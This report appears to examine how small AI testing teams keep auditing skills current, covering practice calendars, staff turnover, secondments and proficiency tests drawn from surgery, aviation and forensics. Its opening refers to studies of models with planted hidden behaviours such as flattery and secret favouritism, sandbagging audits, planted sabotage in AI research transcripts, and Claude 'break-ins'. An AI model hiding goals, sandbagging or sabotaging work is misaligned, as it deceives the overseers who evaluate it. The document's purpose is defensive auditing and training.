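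Once a team knows what is hidden in a model, it needs a new one to practise on. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026) that earlier work had provided only a handful of such models. They have released 56, with hidden behaviours such as flattering the user or secretly favouring one country. Some behaviours are much easier to find than others. An automated investigator using ordinary conversation found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but deference to users in only 17. It also did better on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions than on those that had learned it from examples. A trainer could use these results to rank the models roughly by difficulty, although people may not find the same ones hard.

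Before using a model in an exercise, a trainer should check that it shows the behaviour planted in it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 models, and only seven clearly showed the behaviour they were supposed to have. To pass, a model had to show it in more than half its replies to suitable prompts, and much more often than an ordinary model did. A trainee who reports that one of the other six seems normal may be right.

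None of these games appears to have been meant as training, though in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) the searching team did get a trial round and learned its results before the real one. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a training study. In it, 25 people carried out 104 audits, about half of them on work with planted flaws, and were given the right answer after each one. The auditors didn't improve with practice, but many did only a few audits, so the result is too uncertain to show that such practice is useless.

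### Old models and public contests

Replay takes less work than building new targets. A team can give the transcripts of a past campaign, without the conclusions, to someone who wasn't involved. It can also run old models whose weights are public or that the developer still offers. Either way, the tester finds out the same day whether their conclusions were right, which they may never learn in a real campaign.

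Replaying past cases is especially useful for training judgement. Between July and August 2026, Anthropic changed its interpretation of Claude's break-ins, so a trainer could hand out only the facts known in July and ask for a severity rating and a paragraph of reasons. The later interpretation isn't necessarily correct, but comparing it with their own would teach trainees more than a score alone. Whoever chooses the cases has to include some false alarms, because people would soon learn to call everything serious if every replayed transcript turned out to be serious.

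Public contests let teams practise attacks on current models with immediate scoring, and someone else pays for them. They give almost no practice in threat modelling, assessing severity or reporting. At the university event that Tang and colleagues studied, people who had been to earlier contests didn't visibly do better, so contests may be more useful for seeing what other people try than for building skill.

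### When people learn the exercise

The main weakness of all these substitutes is that people get better at the exercise without getting better at the job. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026) showed people real and faked videos, told them the answers, and then tested them on the same videos again. They scored higher the second time, but still below 70%. They may have learned to spot fakes or just remembered some of the answers, and the experiment can't show which.

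Even without repetition, a planted case can be recognisable as planted. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one projected threat in six looks artificial, for example because it lies at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Screeners spotted these more easily, but the overall effect was small. Without such clues, the miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Planted transcripts might be easier to recognise, because if a language model writes all of them, testers may come to know its style.

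Airports have large collections of threat images. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied had two libraries of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least a tenth of them every year. A screener met roughly 400 projected threats a year, and so would see each image about once in five years. A small AI team with 20 planted excerpts would use the whole set in every campaign. It would need about 50 new excerpts a year to avoid showing anyone the same one twice.

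The released models with hidden behaviours have the same problem. The 56 models share only 14 behaviours, and anyone can read the list. The automated investigator was allowed ten guesses per model. A person who picked ten different behaviours from the list at random would include the right one 71% of the time.

Practice cases also become outdated. Cases based on last year's cheating train people to find that kind of cheating, and regular practice may make them more confident that they would recognise new kinds. Teams could reduce the problem by writing new cases after each campaign, while someone still remembers what was surprising about it.

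### A practice year for the invented team

Suppose the team's six campaigns fall in February, March, April, July, September and November. Testers A and B do three each, while C, D and the biologist do two. The calendar uses six activities:

- **Drill:** 15 minutes on each of two steps of a campaign, every month, for everyone who isn't on one. With four steps in rotation, each comes round every two months, as the 80% target requires.
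- **Refresher:** half a day (four hours) in the week or so before a campaign, using the current tools and a current model.
- **Warm-up:** an hour of excerpts with many planted flaws, before people start reading a campaign's transcripts.
- **Replay:** two hours on an old case, ending with a severity rating.
- **Hidden-behaviour exercise:** a day in which four people investigate a model and the fifth, who chose it, runs the exercise.
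- **Contest:** a day on a public red-teaming challenge.

| Month | On a campaign | Practice | Team hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Nobody | Drill, replay, refresher for A and B | 20.5 |
| February | A, B | Drill, warm-up, refresher for C and the biologist | 11.5 |
| March | C, biologist | Drill, warm-up, refresher for D | 7.5 |
| April | D, biologist | Drill, warm-up | 3.5 |
| May | Nobody | Drill, replay, contest | 52.5 |
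| June | Nobody | Drill, hidden-behaviour exercise, refresher for A and B | 50.5 |
| July | A, B | Drill, warm-up | 3.5 |
| August | Nobody | Drill, replay, refresher for C and D | 20.5 |
| September | C, D | Drill, warm-up | 3.5 |
| October | Nobody | Drill, replay, refresher for A and B | 20.5 |
| November | A, B | Drill, warm-up | 3.5 |
| December | Nobody | Drill, hidden-behaviour exercise | 42.5 |

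The biologist gets no refresher before April because they have only just finished the March campaign. The total is 240 hours a year, or 48 per person, which is 2.7% of the team's working time if each person works 150 hours a month. Preparing the cases might take another 60 hours.

| Activity | Hours a year | What rests on evidence | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drills | 24 | Short, frequent practice helps in resuscitation | That it helps testers, and which steps to drill |
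| Refreshers | 44 | People relearn faster than they first learned | That half a day is enough |
| Warm-ups | 12 | Bursts of frequent targets reduce misses in pictures | That the same holds for transcripts |
| Replays | 40 | Intuition needs prompt, accurate feedback | That four cases a year make a difference |
| Hidden-behaviour exercises | 80 | Nothing direct | All of it |
| Contest | 40 | Nothing direct | All of it |

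Half the hours go to the hidden-behaviour exercise and the contest, the two activities with the least evidence behind them. The hidden-behaviour exercise is still worth trying because it is the only activity in which people have to search a whole model without knowing what kind of flaw to look for. The contest is easier to give up, so if a developer offers the team an extra model in May, the team should test that model instead of running the contest.

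## Staff turnover, rotation and shared caseloads

A practice calendar keeps up a team's skills only if the people who have them stay. If one of the invented team's five members leaves in June, the other four may be unable to do part of the work, even if they are well practised. Exchanging staff or sharing campaigns with other teams can reduce that risk and give people more practice. The US military has tried this with its surgeons, because most of them operate too little in peacetime to meet its standard for going to war.

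### Knowledge that belongs to the team

Suppose tester A can usually work out why a model is doing badly on a test, and D knows whom to call at each developer when access fails. The others don't have to learn either thing as long as they know whom to ask. Psychologists call this arrangement a transactive memory system. It saves a small team a lot of learning, but once D has left, the other four won't know whom to call when access fails.

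Teams also have shared routines. On the invented team, whoever finds an odd transcript might always show it to the person who built the test before calling it cheating. If nobody has written that down, a newcomer won't know to do it, and the others may not think to mention it.

When someone leaves, their records keep the part of their knowledge that was easy to write down. A doctor's records include a patient's blood pressure, but not the doctor's sense of whether the patient will keep taking a daily pill. Schwab (2023), in *The Value of Specific Knowledge*, estimated the value of this unwritten knowledge by following the patients of American military doctors who went overseas. The patients generally stayed at the same clinic with the same electronic record, so the next doctor could read everything the last one had written. Their use of physicians' services still rose by 3% to 5%. Care didn't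 change for many healthy patients, but the rise was 20% or more among those who most needed someone to coordinate their care. The new doctors referred patients to specialists more often, and specialist visits became more expensive. According to the published version of the paper, the extra care brought no observable benefit, at least in fewer hospital admissions or emergency visits.

Schwab acknowledges that lost trust may explain part of this, because patients may tell a new doctor less. Similarly, a developer's engineers might mention a problem to an AI tester they know but not to a stranger.

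In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on interviews with American weapons designers to argue that designing a bomb takes judgement that people acquire by working alongside experienced designers. If a whole generation stopped designing bombs, the skill could disappear even though the documents survived. As further evidence, they noted that the Soviet Union had details of the American bomb from a spy, and British scientists had helped to build it, but both countries took longer to make their own than the Americans had taken to make the first.

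Those delays had other causes too, such as the time needed to produce plutonium. Both countries eventually succeeded, which suggests that capable people can rebuild a skill from partial knowledge if they have time and can run tests. AI testers can try something on a model and see the result within minutes, so they should rebuild lost elicitation skills much faster than bomb designers could rebuild theirs. Rebuilding skill at judging severity is more like the designers' task, because testers seldom learn whether their judgments were right.

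### Forgetting compared with leaving

An organisation can lose knowledge because its people forget or because they leave, and most studies of companies can't tell the two apart. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) uses records of which paramedic went on which ambulance run in Mississippi. It calculates each paramedic's experience from about 613,000 runs to injured people between 1991 and 2005. For the last five years of that period, it also measures performance as the time from the alert to the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Ambulance companies send whichever crew is near and free, so good paramedics don't attract more cases in the way that good surgeons may.

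They modelled a paramedic's experience as

*e*(*t*) = *λ* × *e*(*t* − 1) + *φ*(*t*)

where *e*(*t*) is experience at the end of a three-month period, *φ*(*t*) is the number of runs during it, and *λ* is the share of older experience that still counts. If nobody forgot anything, *λ* would be 1. For paramedics who had left, David and Brachet estimated a separate share, *γ*, which measures how much of their experience the company still benefits from.

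David and Brachet found that *λ* was 0.771 and *γ* was 0.369, so each quarter a company lost about 23% of the value of a current paramedic's past experience and 63% of a departed one's. The departure accounts for the extra 40 points, nearly twice the loss from forgetting. They estimate that when a newcomer replaces an average paramedic, about 62% of the company's loss comes from turnover and 38% from skill decay.

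A company loses more experience when a paramedic leaves than that paramedic would forget in a quarter, but in most quarters most paramedics stay. Companies as a whole kept 69.9% of their experience from one quarter to the next, which is much closer to the figure for current staff. On a rough calculation, forgetting accounts for 23 of the 30 percentage points that companies lost each quarter, and departures for only seven.

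If a company retains 69.9% of its experience each quarter, about 24% is left after a year. David and Brachet compare this with earlier estimates of about 60% for an aircraft manufacturer, 35% for wartime shipbuilders and 5% for pizza franchises, so the rate depends heavily on the work. Losing experience hurts performance less than these percentages suggest. A paramedic with 50% more experience was only about 40 seconds faster.

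The biggest obstacle to applying these figures to AI testers is that paramedics work in pairs, and researchers can attribute a slow run to particular people. David and Brachet warn against generalising to work that people produce jointly. On a joint project, a departure could do less harm than it does among paramedics if colleagues have watched the person work, or more if nobody else learned that person's part of the work.

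### One departure from a team of five

Suppose the invented team's members start with 20 units of experience each, or 100 in all, and nobody tests anything for three months. Using the ambulance figures purely for illustration, the team would keep

- 100 × 0.771 ≈ 77 units if everyone stayed
- 80 × 0.771 + 20 × 0.369 ≈ 69 units if D left at the start.

The team loses 23 units to forgetting and another eight to the departure. Adding these units together treats one person's experience as interchangeable with another's, which may be reasonable if D did the same work as A, B and C. But if the biologist leaves, the team loses nearly all its biology experience, even if the total falls only slightly.

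The number of people who have each skill matters more than the size of the team. Suppose each person independently has a 20% chance of leaving in a given year. The chance that at least one person leaves a team of five is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵), so the team should expect a departure most years. If only one person has a skill, the team has a 20% chance of losing it within the year. That chance falls to 4% if two people have the skill and to below 1% if three do.

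Those figures assume that people leave independently of each other, and often they don't. A reorganisation, a change of government or a competitor's offer can lead several people to leave at once. At CAISI, the American institute, the first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after a new administration took office, and AP has reported other departures since.

CAISI kept testing after Kelly left, but we can't tell from the number of evaluations whether the later ones missed more. The loss also depends on who left. A director probably takes away contacts at the developers and an understanding of what each agreement was meant to allow, while an engineer takes away a feel for how models behave. At an institute as small as CAISI, an area of expertise could easily depend on two or three people.

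A departure does give the people who stay more practice. If the invented team doesn't replace D and still runs six campaigns a year, the other four average three campaigns each instead of 2.4, and the gap between one person's campaigns shrinks from four months to three. But they are also busier and have less time for refreshers.

Schwab's patients kept their full records and still needed more care, so written notes from D probably won't be enough. Teams usually get a few weeks' notice, and if a campaign is under way then, D could instead watch a colleague do D's part of the work and comment whenever the colleague does something D wouldn't. That would bring out things D never thought to write down. No study here tests this kind of handover. It is safer to have two people learn each step long before anyone resigns, because that doesn't depend on a campaign running during the notice period.

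### Bringing a team back together

A team's skill can also fade when nobody leaves, but there is very little research on this. *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition* (Arthur, Naber and colleagues, 2024) reports that a search for work on skill decay since 2012 found 67 papers about individuals and three about teams.

Their own experiment trained 81 students, in 27 teams of three, on a computer simulation of an oil-rig explosion. In team missions, one student controlled the rig workers, another the helicopters and the third the boats. In individual missions, each student controlled all three alone. The training took five hours over two days, and the students came back after an average of 73 days. Some then did an individual mission before their first team mission, while the rest did the team mission first.

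| Type of mission | Done first after the gap | Score before the gap | Score after the gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Team mission | 207 | 114 | 93 |
| Team | Individual mission | 234 | 199 | 35 |
| Individual | Team mission | 123 | 69 | 54 |
| Individual | Individual mission | 114 | 60 | 54 |

Ten minutes of individual practice was associated with a much smaller loss in team performance, but a team mission did not help individual scores. Arthur and colleagues explain that someone practising alone has to perform every role, while a team member practises only their own.

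They hadn't predicted this result and say that it needs replicating. Only ten teams did the team mission first, and the students had barely met outside the laboratory. Each group also kept the order it had used in training, so the difference might have begun before the gap. Individual practice probably doesn't restore everything a team loses. Arthur and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Cooke and colleagues in which teams controlled a simulated drone. Differences in how the members interacted accounted for more of those teams' decline than differences in individual ability.

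Still, the idea takes little effort to try. In the refresher before a campaign, each member of the invented team could run a small test alone from start to finish: set up the environment, get a model to perform, read the transcript and rate what it shows. Two of them could then run one together. The solo exercise would also ensure that a second person had done each step at least once.

### How the US military keeps surgeons in practice

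Military surgeons must be ready to treat severe wounds that they rarely see in peacetime. The military measures their readiness with the KSA (knowledge, skills and abilities) score, which gives each operation points for its type and complexity and adds them up over the year. *Clinical Readiness Program*, by Holt, Hueman and colleagues, describes a trial of the score at six military facilities, where orthopaedic surgeons were more likely than general surgeons to reach the threshold.

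Few general surgeons reach it. Dalton, Remick and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of Surgical Volume in Military Medical Treatment Facilities*, found that 97 (16.7%) did in 2015 and 68 (10.1%) in 2019. Those figures imply that the number of surgeons rose from about 580 to about 670. Over the same years, the general surgery operations that earn points fell by 25.6% in military hospitals, from 128,377 to 95,461, so more surgeons were sharing fewer operations. Patients still needed surgery, and civilian hospitals did slightly more of these operations for people with military insurance than before.

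The pandemic then reduced the surgeons' practice further. *Changes in Surgical Volume in Military Medical Treatment Facilities* (Schoenfeld, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports a 36% fall in the readiness measure and a 61% fall for aneurysm repair.

One remedy is to send surgeons to work in busier hospitals. Sheldon, Bozzay and Brown (2023), in *Case Volume and Readiness to Deploy*, studied nine surgeons at a military hospital that encouraged this. In 2021 the surgeons did 1,575 operations at their own hospital, 606 at other hospitals under training agreements, and 167 in off-duty jobs. Three of the nine reached the threshold of 14,000 points through work at their own hospital alone. Including the outside work raised that number to seven and the average score by 56%.

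The score counts operations, so it was bound to rise when these surgeons did more of them. Sheldon and colleagues show that outside work can supply the missing practice, but not that wounded soldiers would do better. The score also depends on how it is calculated. Yonge, Schaetzel and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing combat readiness for military surgeons without trauma fellowship training*, followed one Navy surgeon who worked at three hospitals over 11 months. The surgeon earned 5,954 points at a civilian trauma centre and 2,707 at the Navy hospital. At an Army hospital, the same work earned 5,278 points under one method and 3,297 under another.

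The biggest gains may go to people whose own hospital gives them almost no hands-on work. Nieberg (2025), in *Military doctors say they're not getting enough hands-on experience for combat care*, reports the Defense Department Inspector General's findings. One critical care doctor had personally done only ten procedures at a military hospital since 2018, compared with 950 as an off-duty volunteer at a civilian hospital and on a nine-month deployment. The doctor had also supervised trainees at the military hospital, but said this was no substitute for doing the procedures. A senior AI tester who only reviews other people's campaigns may be in a similar position.

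Nieberg also describes a survey of military emergency doctors in which junior officers' most common reason for leaving was worry about losing their skills. If AI testers feel the same way, a team that gives them too few cases will see their skills decay and then see them leave. More practice would help with both problems.

Sending people elsewhere to practise has drawbacks. A surgeon at a civilian hospital isn't treating patients at home, and surgeons usually go alone. In a commentary quoted in *Military Surgeons Are Losing Medical Skills, Study Says* (2021), Lesly Dossett and Justin Dimick objected that partnerships don't train the rest of the surgical team, including nurses, anaesthesia staff and technicians. Huckman and Pisano's finding that heart surgeons' practice at one hospital didn't improve their results at another makes this a serious objection.

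The military has used these partnerships for years but has not fully assessed what they contribute to readiness, according to *Defense Health Care* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The report also found that the agency responsible for military hospitals doesn't know how many partnerships exist. GAO warns that without such data the military may send people away for practice when they would be more useful at home.

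### Rotating, pooling and concentrating

Small teams can change how much practice each specialist gets in three main ways. They can rotate people through busier teams, pool their cases so that every specialist can work on any of them, or concentrate each kind of case in fewer places. Health systems sometimes enforce concentration with minimum-volume rules, which forbid a hospital to perform a type of operation unless it does enough of them each year. Germany has such rules for several operations.

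To compare them, suppose three teams each have one biologist and run two biology campaigns a year, one in March and one in April. Each campaign needs one biologist for a month.

| Arrangement | Campaigns a year per biologist | Longest gap | Biologists still in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each team works alone | 2 | 10 months | 3 |
| Each biologist also joins a campaign at a busier institute in September | 3 | 5 months | 3 |
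| The teams pool their six campaigns and spread them over the year | 2 | 5 months | 3 |
| One biologist does all six, spread over the year | 6 | 1 month | 1 |

**Rotation** is the only one of these options that gives everyone more cases, because the extra cases come from another institute. If the gain from training halves every 6.5 months, a biologist who waits ten months starts the next campaign with 34% of it, and one who waits five months starts with 59%. The visitor may also bring home a better scaffold or way of reading transcripts. But the busier institute has to be willing to host someone who needs a week or two to learn its tools, and the home team loses that person for a month.

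The work also has to be similar enough to the work at home. In the ambulance data, experience with medical emergencies such as strokes didn't clearly help paramedics treat injuries. A biologist who spends September running somebody else's automated question sets may not get much better at judging laboratory protocols. There is also a risk that a tester who enjoys a month at a large institute will apply for a job there and not come back.

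**Pooling** can make the gaps between each biologist's cases more even, but it doesn't add cases. With six campaigns a year and three biologists, each still averages two. The gaps even out only if the campaigns fall at different times. If all three teams need a biologist in the same month because a developer has just finished a model, pooling can't spread the work across the year.

Pooling helps judgement much more, because several people can judge the same finding. If each campaign turns up two or three serious findings, a member of the invented team sees about six a year. Three such teams running six campaigns each would have about 45. Everyone could rate each finding alone, then compare ratings in a monthly meeting. At 20 minutes a finding, this would take each person 15 hours a year and give them more than seven times as many severity judgements to make. They still wouldn't learn which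 ratings were right, but they would learn where theirs differ from other people's.

The main obstacle to sharing caseloads is confidentiality. Developers share unreleased models with a particular institute under a particular agreement, and a finding about biological weapons can be dangerous in itself. Each extra team with access makes a leak more likely. Teams could avoid most of these problems by pooling findings about models that anyone can download, or by waiting until the developer has repaired a flaw. If they wait, though, the older findings give less practice with current models.

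**Concentration** gives one person far more practice and the others none. A minimum-volume rule makes this explicit. If there are *c* campaigns a year with *k* specialists on each, and the rule requires *m* campaigns a year from everyone, then the number of specialists can't exceed

*N* = *c* × *k* / *m*

With six campaigns, one biologist on each and a minimum of four campaigns per biologist, *N* is 1.5, so the three teams together could keep only one biologist's skills current. If that person resigned, the teams would have no biologist with current skills.

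Surgery gives the best argument for accepting this. For rare operations such as removal of the oesophagus, patients are far less likely to die at busy hospitals, and they don't benefit from having several mediocre surgeons to choose from. But patients who live far from a large centre have to travel, and some may decide against an operation they need. Concentrating operations can also leave trainees short of practice. *Practice patterns of hepatobiliary surgery within the military* cites a finding that American trainees now complete fewer complex liver, pancreas and bile-duct operations, possibly because a few centres do more of them. Military surgeons also get less practice, because military hospitals have increasingly referred combat-relevant operations to specialist centres elsewhere.

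Access would also be a problem with a single AI testing centre, which would probably give priority to the largest developers and the most widely used languages. A small developer might wait months for a test, and a government without its own testers would have to rely on another country's account of its findings.

Concentrating the caseload is also less attractive in AI testing than in surgery because two teams can test the same model. If a biologist who does two campaigns a year misses 20 flaws in 100, tripling the caseload would reduce that to between 15 and 18, based on the two learning curves from the discussion of practice volume. If two biologists with the smaller caseload tested the model separately and their misses were independent, together they would miss only four. Even if half of each one's misses were flaws that neither could recognise, together they would miss about 11. Two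 tests take twice as much work, but for an important model, two independent teams may find more flaws than a single highly practised team would.

This depends on the two teams being independent. Rotation and pooling make teams more alike, because people take their habits with them, and after a few years of exchanges the teams may overlook the same flaws. It would be sensible for the teams to judge findings together, since judging benefits from comparison, but to design their attacks separately.

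### What AI testers already share

AI testing bodies already use versions of these arrangements, mostly for reasons other than practice. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the group of government bodies that drew up the list of agreed practices, run joint tests in which several of them examine the same models. A joint test can give a small institute an extra campaign, and it gives testers a rare chance to see whether others get the same result from the same model. When results differ, the cause may be a difference in scaffolds or settings that each team would otherwise have taken for granted. However, joint tests mainly give practice in designing and running tests, and they are too infrequent to fill most of the gaps in a specialist's year.

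The British and American institutes also jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Models that anyone can download, like Kimi K3, are the easiest to share because neither institute needs the developer's permission to involve the other. The amount of practice each institute gets depends on how they divide the work. If both run the full set of tests and then compare results, each gets a whole campaign's practice and a second opinion. Splitting the tests, with one institute taking cyber and the other biology, saves time, but each institute's specialists in the field it doesn't cover get no practice.

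Secondments, in which staff work temporarily for another organisation before returning, are the closest equivalent to military surgeons' rotations. When the two institutes signed an agreement in April 2024, they said they would explore exchanging staff. Some people at Japan's institute already hold posts elsewhere. This may keep them in touch with a wider range of work, or it may leave them less time for testing.

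The newest arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside an AI company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to it. According to the news agency ANI, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Embedding could do more for practice than any other arrangement. An embedded tester wouldn't have to wait for a developer to offer access and could follow a model from one version to the next, so their knowledge would stay current. If the invented team embedded one of its five members for a year, the other four would average three campaigns each, as they would after a departure, but the fifth would return when the year ended.

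How much the embedded tester gains depends on what the company lets them do. Someone who mainly reads the company's own results would practise judgement but not elicitation, like the military doctor who supervised procedures without performing them. Confidentiality rules might also prevent them from telling their home team what they learned, in which case only their own skill would grow.

Keeping the tester independent is harder. A tester who depends on a company for a desk, access and daily social contact may become slower to call a finding serious without noticing. They may also start to think like the developers and attack the model where it is already defended, as one of Ren and colleagues' interviewees warned. A team could limit both effects by keeping each placement to a few months, paying the tester from its own budget, and having someone who has never worked at the company rate the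 same findings.

Nobody appears to have measured whether joint tests, secondments or embedding make AI testers better. Teams could start by keeping simple records of who took part, which steps they did themselves, and how long it had been since they last did them. The US military kept such records for only some of its partnerships, and years later it still can't say what the partnerships contributed to its surgeons' readiness.

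## Testing whether a small team is still proficient

Records of who worked on which campaign show whether a tester is current, meaning they have done the task lately, but not whether they do it well enough to be proficient. Someone can read transcripts every month and overlook the same kind of problem every time. Aviation regulators have had to decide when recent practice is enough and when a pilot must pass a test.

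### What pilots have to show

US rules in eCFR's *Recent flight experience* require a pilot in command who carries other people to have made at least three take-offs and three landings in the past 90 days, handling the controls alone and in the same class of aircraft. For night flights, the take-offs and landings must also have been at night. A pilot who has lapsed can make the three take-offs and landings alone by day, without an observer, and then carry passengers. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* sets the same numbers for airline crews, who must use the type of aeroplane they will fly or an approved simulator.

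The rule is stricter for flying on instruments, for example in cloud. The pilot must have made six instrument approaches and done some other exercises in the past six months. Pilots who have failed to meet that requirement for more than six months must pass a proficiency check with an examiner, an authorised instructor or another approved person, because they can no longer restore their status by practising.

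Counting landings is easy, but the count doesn't measure how well a pilot lands. Three poor landings satisfy the rule, and a pilot's currency lapses on day 91 even if they would still land perfectly. The count also covers only landings. The airline pilots tested in the Boeing 747 simulator flew regularly, yet nearly all made serious navigation errors. The US military's readiness score for surgeons has the same limitation.

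A pilot's proficiency check reveals poor flying directly, but it covers one day and a standard list of exercises, and the pilot can prepare for it. It may miss how the pilot flies on an ordinary day or copes with something that isn't on the list.

The invented team's average tester has four months between campaigns, so a 90-day rule would leave them out of date before each one. If the rule counted whole campaigns, someone could also satisfy it by only launching automated question sets. A useful rule would name the step a tester must have done recently, such as attacking a model by hand or rating a serious finding.

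### Why a small team's results reveal so little

Suppose someone plants five flaws in a test and the team finds four. That looks like a detection rate of 80%, but the true rate, *p*, could be very different. The low end of a 95% confidence interval is the rate at which a team would find four or more of the five only 2.5% of the time:

5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.28

The high end is the rate at which it would find four or fewer only 2.5% of the time:

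1 − *p*⁵ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.99

The same calculation for larger tests gives these results:

| Flaws found | 95% interval for the true detection rate |
|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 28% to 99% |
| 8 of 10 | 44% to 97% |
| 16 of 20 | 56% to 94% |
| 32 of 40 | 64% to 91% |

Five flaws are also too few to reveal a decline. If a team's true rate falls from 80% to 60%, it still has a 34% chance of finding at least four of the five. A team that has stayed at 80% has a 26% chance of finding three or fewer and appearing to have declined.

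A team learns even less about its skill from a real campaign, because nobody knows how many flaws it missed. Finding none may mean that the model is safe or that the team is weak. Suppose half of all models have one serious flaw, which a strong team finds 90% of the time and a weak team 40% of the time. The strong team will report nothing in 55% of its campaigns and the weak team in 80%. If a team was equally likely to be strong or weak beforehand, one clean report would raise the chance that it is weak only from 50% to 59%.

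Hospitals have a similar problem even though they can count every death. Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer (2004), in *Surgical Mortality as an Indicator of Hospital Quality*, calculated how many operations a hospital would have to do for a death rate twice the national average to be detectable. For removal of the oesophagus it was 77, which only 1% of the American hospitals doing the operation reached in three years. For hip replacement, where deaths are rare, it was 2,668. Coronary bypass was the only one of the seven operations studied that most hospitals performed often enough.

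### Asking people how good they are

Self-assessment is easier than testing but a poor guide to doctors' skill. *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence* (Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues, 2006) reviewed studies that compared doctors' self-ratings with outside measures. In 13 of 20 comparisons, the two had little or no relation, or an inverse one. In several of the studies, the least skilled doctors and the most confident ones judged themselves least accurately.

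In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Justin Kruger and David Dunning found that people in the bottom quarter on tests of humour, grammar and logic scored around the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves around the 62nd. Part of that gap is statistical. Low scorers have often been unlucky as well as unskilled, and most people rate themselves above average, so the lowest scorers would overrate themselves even if everyone judged their own skill equally badly. Whatever the cause, a team lead can't identify the weakest tester by asking people whether they feel out of practice.

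### Tests that look like ordinary work

Forensic laboratories have tested their examiners for decades, and accredited laboratories are required to. In most of these tests, examiners know they are being tested. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that the tests are a weak measure of skill. On one major vendor's firearms tests, examiners generally make errors 1% of the time or less, and the vendor's president has acknowledged commercial pressure to make the tests easier. AI evaluators who advertised their scores to clients would also have a commercial reason to prefer easy tests.

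One of the vendor's 2023 tests had very different results. Examiners had to say whether any of four bullets came from the same gun as a sample bullet. None of the four bullets did. One came from an obviously different type of gun, and 98% of examiners ruled it out. For the other three, 19% of answers were false matches, 32% were correct exclusions and the rest were "inconclusive".

Some examiners who declared a match had assumed the test must contain one. A tester who knows a batch contains planted flaws may likewise report something doubtful just to have found one, so some batches should contain none. The results also depended heavily on the scoring rule. The vendor accepted "inconclusive" as well as the true answer, partly because so many examiners had chosen it. If only the true answer had counted, about two thirds of the answers on those three bullets would have been wrong.

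Blind tests avoid some of these problems by looking like ordinary cases. In a 1977 national study in the United States, laboratories reported more false matches and missed more real ones on blind samples than on declared tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Houston Forensic Science Center runs blind tests. Its quality staff, who work separately from the examiners, invent a suspect and an offence. They package blood with a known alcohol level, or fingerprints from staff volunteers, and submit the evidence through the police property room. They submitted 973 samples between 2015 and 2018, and analysts recognised only about 5% as tests.

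Results accumulate slowly, however. The centre's firearms section aims for one blind case a month, about 5% of its casework. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports 51 completed cases in five and a half years. The examiners never declared a false match or a false exclusion, but if 5.7% of cases led to an error, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 51 cases. Two examiners also had to agree on each conclusion, so the results measure the laboratory's procedure more than any one person's skill.

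Examiners also avoided many possible errors by answering "inconclusive", which they did in 225 of the 558 usable determinations (40%) and in 74% of those where the items came from different guns. The centre counted these answers as satisfactory because it had deliberately included some poor-quality or difficult items. An AI tester could similarly avoid being wrong by writing "needs further investigation" on every odd transcript, so a team should count such answers separately.

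### A check for AI evaluators

No one appears to have tried a full proficiency check on AI evaluators in a study, but a small team could base one on the forensic tests. It would need three parts, because reading transcripts, attacking a model and judging severity are different skills.

**Planted flaws of graded difficulty.** Before people read a campaign's transcripts, a colleague who isn't on the campaign adds some that contain planted flaws, eight on average. The number varies, and is sometimes zero, so nobody can guess it. Easy flaws show whether something has gone badly wrong, such as a tester skipping half of each transcript. Hard ones separate good testers from adequate ones. The colleague keeps a list of the planted transcripts and removes them before the team calculates its results. Houston's crime lab similarly keeps its mock DNA profiles out of the national database.

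If each planted transcript takes three hours to write and check, and both testers on the campaign spend an hour reading each one, the work takes 40 hours per campaign, or 240 a year. The team would get 48 results a year, slightly more than in the last row of the table of intervals. Each tester would read only about 19 of the transcripts a year and would need two years to reach 40. By then, the oldest results would measure how well the tester read transcripts from models that developers may have withdrawn.

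A pass mark for a single campaign would be unfair. If testers had to find six flaws out of eight, one who usually finds 80% would fail about 20% of the time, and one who usually finds half would pass 14% of the time. A low score is a good reason to give someone extra practice and test them again, but not to take them off the work.

If ten teams share a test with eight flaws to find, a team that misses two can see whether the other teams missed them too. *GITAD 2020* describes a forensic genetics test that grew from eight laboratories to 58 institutions in 20 years, partly because it was free. But pooled results mostly show how hard the flaws are and how teams do on average, so they can't make up for having few results from any one team.

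**A second team that repeats part of a campaign.** Repeating a campaign can give a rough idea of how many real flaws a team missed. Suppose the invented team finds 12 flaws, a second team working separately finds 10, and eight are on both lists. The invented team found eight of the other team's ten, so its detection rate is about 80%, and the estimated total is

*N* = 12 × 10 / 8 = 15

The two teams found 14 different flaws between them, which leaves an estimated one that both missed. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that all the flaws are equally easy to find and that the teams miss them independently. If both teams overlook the same kinds of flaw, the estimated total will be too low and both teams will look better than they are. The confidence interval for a detection rate of eight out of ten is also wide, at 44% to 97%. If neither team finds anything,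 the formula gives no answer, and only planted flaws can show whether the teams could have found any.

A second team can also expose bad elicitation, for example by getting a model to score 60% on tasks where the first team got 45%.

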